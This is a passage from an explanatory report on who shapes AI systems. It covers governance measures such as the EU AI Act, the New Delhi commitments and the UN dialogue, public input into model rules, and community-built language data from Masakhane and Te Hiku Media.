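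Countries can sign a declaration without having helped to write it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits India and the African Union with helping to shape the 2025 Paris summit, but concludes that more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the growing number of high-level AI events has contributed to a system that marginalises many developing countries' priorities.

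Many countries in the Global South have also written their own AI rules. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarises an index of how responsibly countries govern AI. National frameworks in the Global South now cover 4.7 of the index's topics on average, up from 2.5 in its first edition. But only 45 per cent of active frameworks there had evidence of implementation, compared with 55 per cent worldwide.

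### Women's share of AI jobs

UN bodies give different figures for women's share of the AI workforce. UNDP's *AI, gender bias and development* (2025) puts it at 22 per cent overall and less than 14 per cent in senior posts. UN Women put it at about 30 per cent in June 2026, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth.

Both figures seem to come from older studies of online professional profiles, so they do not mean that women's share rose by eight points in eight months. UN Women has elsewhere traced the 30 per cent to the World Economic Forum's gender gap report for 2023, which used LinkedIn data. The 22 and 14 per cent match figures in a 2024 study by the think tank interface, which covered about 1.6 million AI professionals.

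The most likely reason for the difference is that the studies counted different people as AI workers. Suppose that 22 of every 100 engineers who build AI systems are women. If a broader definition adds 50 people in related jobs, 23 of them women, the share becomes:

(22 + 23) / (100 + 50) = 30%

The figure for senior posts is the most relevant to who makes decisions, but it covers the whole industry rather than the few companies that build the leading models. UNDP argues that a more diverse industry would be more likely to notice and remove bias. That is plausible for decisions about what to build and test, though the experiment with 400 engineers produced no evidence that women's code was less biased than men's.

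### What current rules require

Four recent measures try to make AI work for people whom developers have neglected. Only the European Union's AI Act is binding.

| Measure | Who decides | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | EU lawmakers, with standards bodies filling in the detail | Yes, for high-risk systems | Mostly the developer, with national authorities able to investigate |
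| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | The companies, with the Indian government | No | The companies report on themselves |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and others discuss, and two co-chairs write a summary | No | Nobody, because it creates no duties |
| Joint language commitment | A coalition of companies, charities, governments and researchers | No | The coalition reports on itself |

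Under Article 10, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Developers must consider the place and setting in which they intend people to use the system, and check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. A company selling software for screening job applicants in Poland could therefore not assume that American CVs were good enough. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

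None of this applies yet, because the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 10 will not cover a chatbot that gives a woman advice about her marriage, because that is not a high-risk use. It also will not cover hiring software that employers use only in India.

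The Act also treats the two proposed causes of bias differently. It requires better data, but mentions diverse development teams and the participation of affected people only in Article 95, as possible subjects for voluntary codes of conduct. If the decision-maker view is right, the binding part of the law deals with a symptom. For instance, representative data would not have helped the Indian women who repaid loans that were in their male relatives' names unless someone had known to ask whose loans they were.

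The New Delhi commitments are closer to what speakers of neglected languages need, but much vaguer. India's technology minister announced them at the February summit. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. Under the second of the two commitments, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages and cultures, but remain free to choose their own tools and methods, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

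The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which they describe their own practices. The first commitment, to publish data about how people use AI, is due by the next summit, planned for Geneva in 2027. Reports on the second commitment mention no deadline, minimum number of languages or required score, so a company could apparently meet it by testing its AI on an American exam translated into Hindi.

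Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitments a "massive step forward" but warn that they could become a box-checking exercise. A translated American health test, for example, might include few questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries. They want evaluators to be independent of the companies and companies to publish detailed results regularly.

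Experience with earlier pledges supports their concern. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the American government in 2023. The average score was 52 per cent, and the best, OpenAI's, was 83 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores depend on what the companies disclosed, so some may have kept promises without publishing the evidence. But outsiders cannot rely on promises they cannot check, and the New Delhi commitments have the same weakness.

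### What the UN dialogue and the language coalition can do

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue so that all governments could discuss AI. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. A separate UN panel of 40 scientists and experts from every region presented its preliminary findings. By attendance, the session was far more inclusive than the initiatives the advisory body had counted two years earlier.

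The session produced a summary by the co-chairs instead of an agreement. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI has promise as well as cultural and linguistic implications, countries need more computing power and skills, developers and governments must respect human rights, and no one can govern AI alone. The list singles out children for protection but does not mention women. It also contains no commitments, and the next session is not until May 2027.

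DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) identified the choice between voluntary and binding global norms as one of the defining debates for Geneva. Nolan reported that in New Delhi the White House's science adviser had already rejected centralised oversight and urged other countries to build on American technology. Since American companies make many of the most widely used models, a UN agreement without the United States would have limited effect on them. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still regard the forum as a rare opening while other opportunities to cooperate are declining.

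The joint language commitment has the most specific goal of the four. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets a five-year goal of making AI usable, in speech and writing, for about 3.4 billion people whose languages today's models neglect. The partners include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the World Bank and the African research network Masakhane. They plan to collect open language data, build benchmarks, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy, consent and communities' control of their data.

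The goal does not define how well a tool must work before someone counts as able to use it. The partners will build the benchmarks and report the progress, and the commitment names no outside body to check either. A goal that counts people also gives the coalition little reason to work on small languages. About 200,000 people can hold a conversation in Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand. Serving all of them would contribute:

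200,000 / 3,400,000,000 ≈ 0.006%

The coalition could reach its target with the languages of large populations and leave out thousands of others.

### Letting the public write a model's rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an early experiment on whether public input changes a model (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They asked roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote.

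The researchers favoured proposals that had support in every opinion group. With two groups, a proposal's score is roughly:

P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose group 1 contains 80 per cent of the participants and group 2 the rest. One proposal has the support of 95 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2, while another has the support of 80 per cent of each. The first would win a simple vote by 84 per cent to 80. But multiplying the two groups' levels of support gives the first a score of only 0.38, against 0.64 for the second, so the larger group cannot simply outvote the smaller one.

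The method has a drawback for minorities too. If 95 per cent of the small group wants a rule but only 40 per cent of the large group does, the rule also scores 0.38. And because Polis groups people by their votes, it gives no special protection to women's shared concerns if women are spread across both groups.

The researchers turned the winning proposals into a constitution for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. They trained one model on each. The model trained on the publicly written constitution had lower bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of stereotypes, with no loss of ability in language or mathematics. People found the two models about equally helpful and harmless.

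This is some of the best evidence that changing who writes the rules can change a system even when the pretraining data stays the same, as the decision-maker view predicts. But it does not show that the public's involvement caused the change. The public's rules emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same result by writing similar rules. A stronger test would compare several constitutions written by members of the public with several written by employees. Anthropic's researchers also supplied the first proposals, removed duplicates and reworded the winning ones. Both the participants and the stereotype test were American.

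The experiment had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle from this research about respecting disability rights. The participants had some influence, but the company decided which of the public's rules to adopt.

Later projects have included more countries. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. The published results covered changes in the participants' opinions but not in any chatbot's behavior. In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people from various countries. Where the two differed, OpenAI revised some rules and kept others. Neither project repeated the comparison between two trained models, so the best experimental evidence on public input is still three years old and limited to Americans.

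### Data that communities collect themselves

Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in Zulu, is a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages. Its early members included translators and other speakers with no training in machine learning. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Nekoto and colleagues presented translation datasets and test results for more than 30 African languages, many of which previously had none.

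The network has since shown that small amounts of good data can help a great deal. Adelani and colleagues (2022) built a collection of translated news in 16 African languages for *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* They found that the most effective way to produce a translation system was to further train a large existing model on a few thousand of these high-quality translations.

In *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022), Adelani and colleagues tested how well models could find the names of people, places and organisations in 20 African languages. They trained models on the task in one language and tested them in another. Training in the best-matched language instead of English raised the score by an average of 14 points out of 100. English is the usual choice because it has the most data, and researchers could not have found a better one without data in other African languages. Members of the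 network also built the IrokoBench tests.

These projects changed both the data and the people in charge, so they cannot show which change mattered more. An audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, *Quality at a Glance* (2022), helps separate the two. Volunteers, many of them speakers of the languages, inspected 205 collections of web text that other researchers had released for training. At least 15 contained no usable text in the labelled language. Anyone who looked only at the size of the datasets would have thought these languages had data. But people who did not speak the languages could also spot many of the problems, which had often been missed because nobody had cared enough to look.

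Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition for its own language. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. The chip company Nvidia reported in 2024 that the resulting system transcribed Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and mixtures of Māori and English with 82 per cent. That is accurate enough to make archived broadcasts searchable, though a court would still need a human transcriber. The figures do not come from a shared test, so they cannot show whether Te Hiku's system is better than those of large companies.

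Masakhane and Te Hiku handle data ownership differently. Masakhane usually publishes its data openly, sometimes for non-commercial use only, so that African researchers can build on it. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of its recordings rather than their owner. Its licence lets others use them only with permission and for the benefit of Māori, and Te Hiku has refused to sell them to outside companies.

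The language coalition wants data under open licences that "every builder" can use, but it also wants to respect data sovereignty. These aims can conflict, because once data is open, a community can no longer refuse a company whose plans it dislikes. Some African lawyers and researchers have proposed a compromise, the Nwulite Obodo licence, under which users in developing countries get free access and those in rich countries are asked to share the benefits.

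### The case that inclusion is token or extractive

Critics argue that companies often collect people's labour or approval without giving them any power. Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They point out that annotators and users already take part in building AI systems, often unpaid or without knowing it, so participation does not by itself make a system just. Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* and found that most projects consulted people about details, while developers decided whether to build a system and what to build.

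Te Hiku's staff have accused OpenAI of extraction. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition system it released in 2022, partly on 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had recorded in its campaign. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023), Mahelona and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not explained where the audio came from or whether Māori had agreed to its use. They feared that companies would sell the language back to its speakers. Their complaint concerns who controls and profits from the language, so greater accuracy would not resolve it.

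Limited inclusion can still improve a system. Anthropic kept control of its experiment, yet the model trained on the public's rules was less biased. Bhatia and colleagues describe how Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with community health workers in India to build a set of tests called Samiksha. The workers told them which terms patients use and how long patients like answers to be, which an engineer could not have learned from a translated exam. But such tests help patients only if somebody changes the model in response, and Bhatia and colleagues report that technology companies tend to consult outside experts sporadically and as an afterthought.

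*Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviews earlier research and argues that marginalised language communities need ways to hold developers accountable, as well as better data. One way to tell whether inclusion is token is to ask what happens when the people consulted say no. Te Hiku can refuse a request for its recordings, whereas the Americans in Anthropic's experiment could not have stopped the company from ignoring them.

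### The case that inclusion slows useful work

Obtaining consent, agreeing on licences and training local researchers all take time, and people could be using an imperfect tool in the meantime. Large companies can also cover far more languages than any community project does. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) recognises speech in more than 1,600 languages and gets fewer than one in ten characters wrong in 78 per cent of them. A farmer who cannot read may prefer a decent speech tool this year to a better, locally controlled one several years from now.

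A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that a company could release a quick version of a tool now, which would give its users one unit of benefit a year. A version built with the community would take two years longer and give v units a year. Over ten years, the totals are:

Quick version: 10 × 1 = 10

Community version: 8 × v

The community version is better if it is more than 25% more useful per year than the quick version (v > 1.25). That is easy to achieve if the quick version misunderstands medical terms, but hard if it already works well. Releasing the quick version first and replacing it later would give 2 + 8v, which is better than waiting, whatever v is, as long as the quick version does no harm.

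Inclusion also doesn't necessarily slow development. Te Hiku collected its recordings in ten days, probably because people trusted a Māori broadcaster. Meta paid local speakers and worked with African and other language organisations to record languages that have little audio online. For such languages, asking speakers may be the fastest way to get data.

The strongest reason to settle consent first is that mistakes about it are hard to undo. A company can replace a poor speech tool, but once it has trained a model on a community's recordings and published the model for anyone to download, the speakers cannot withdraw their voices from every copy.
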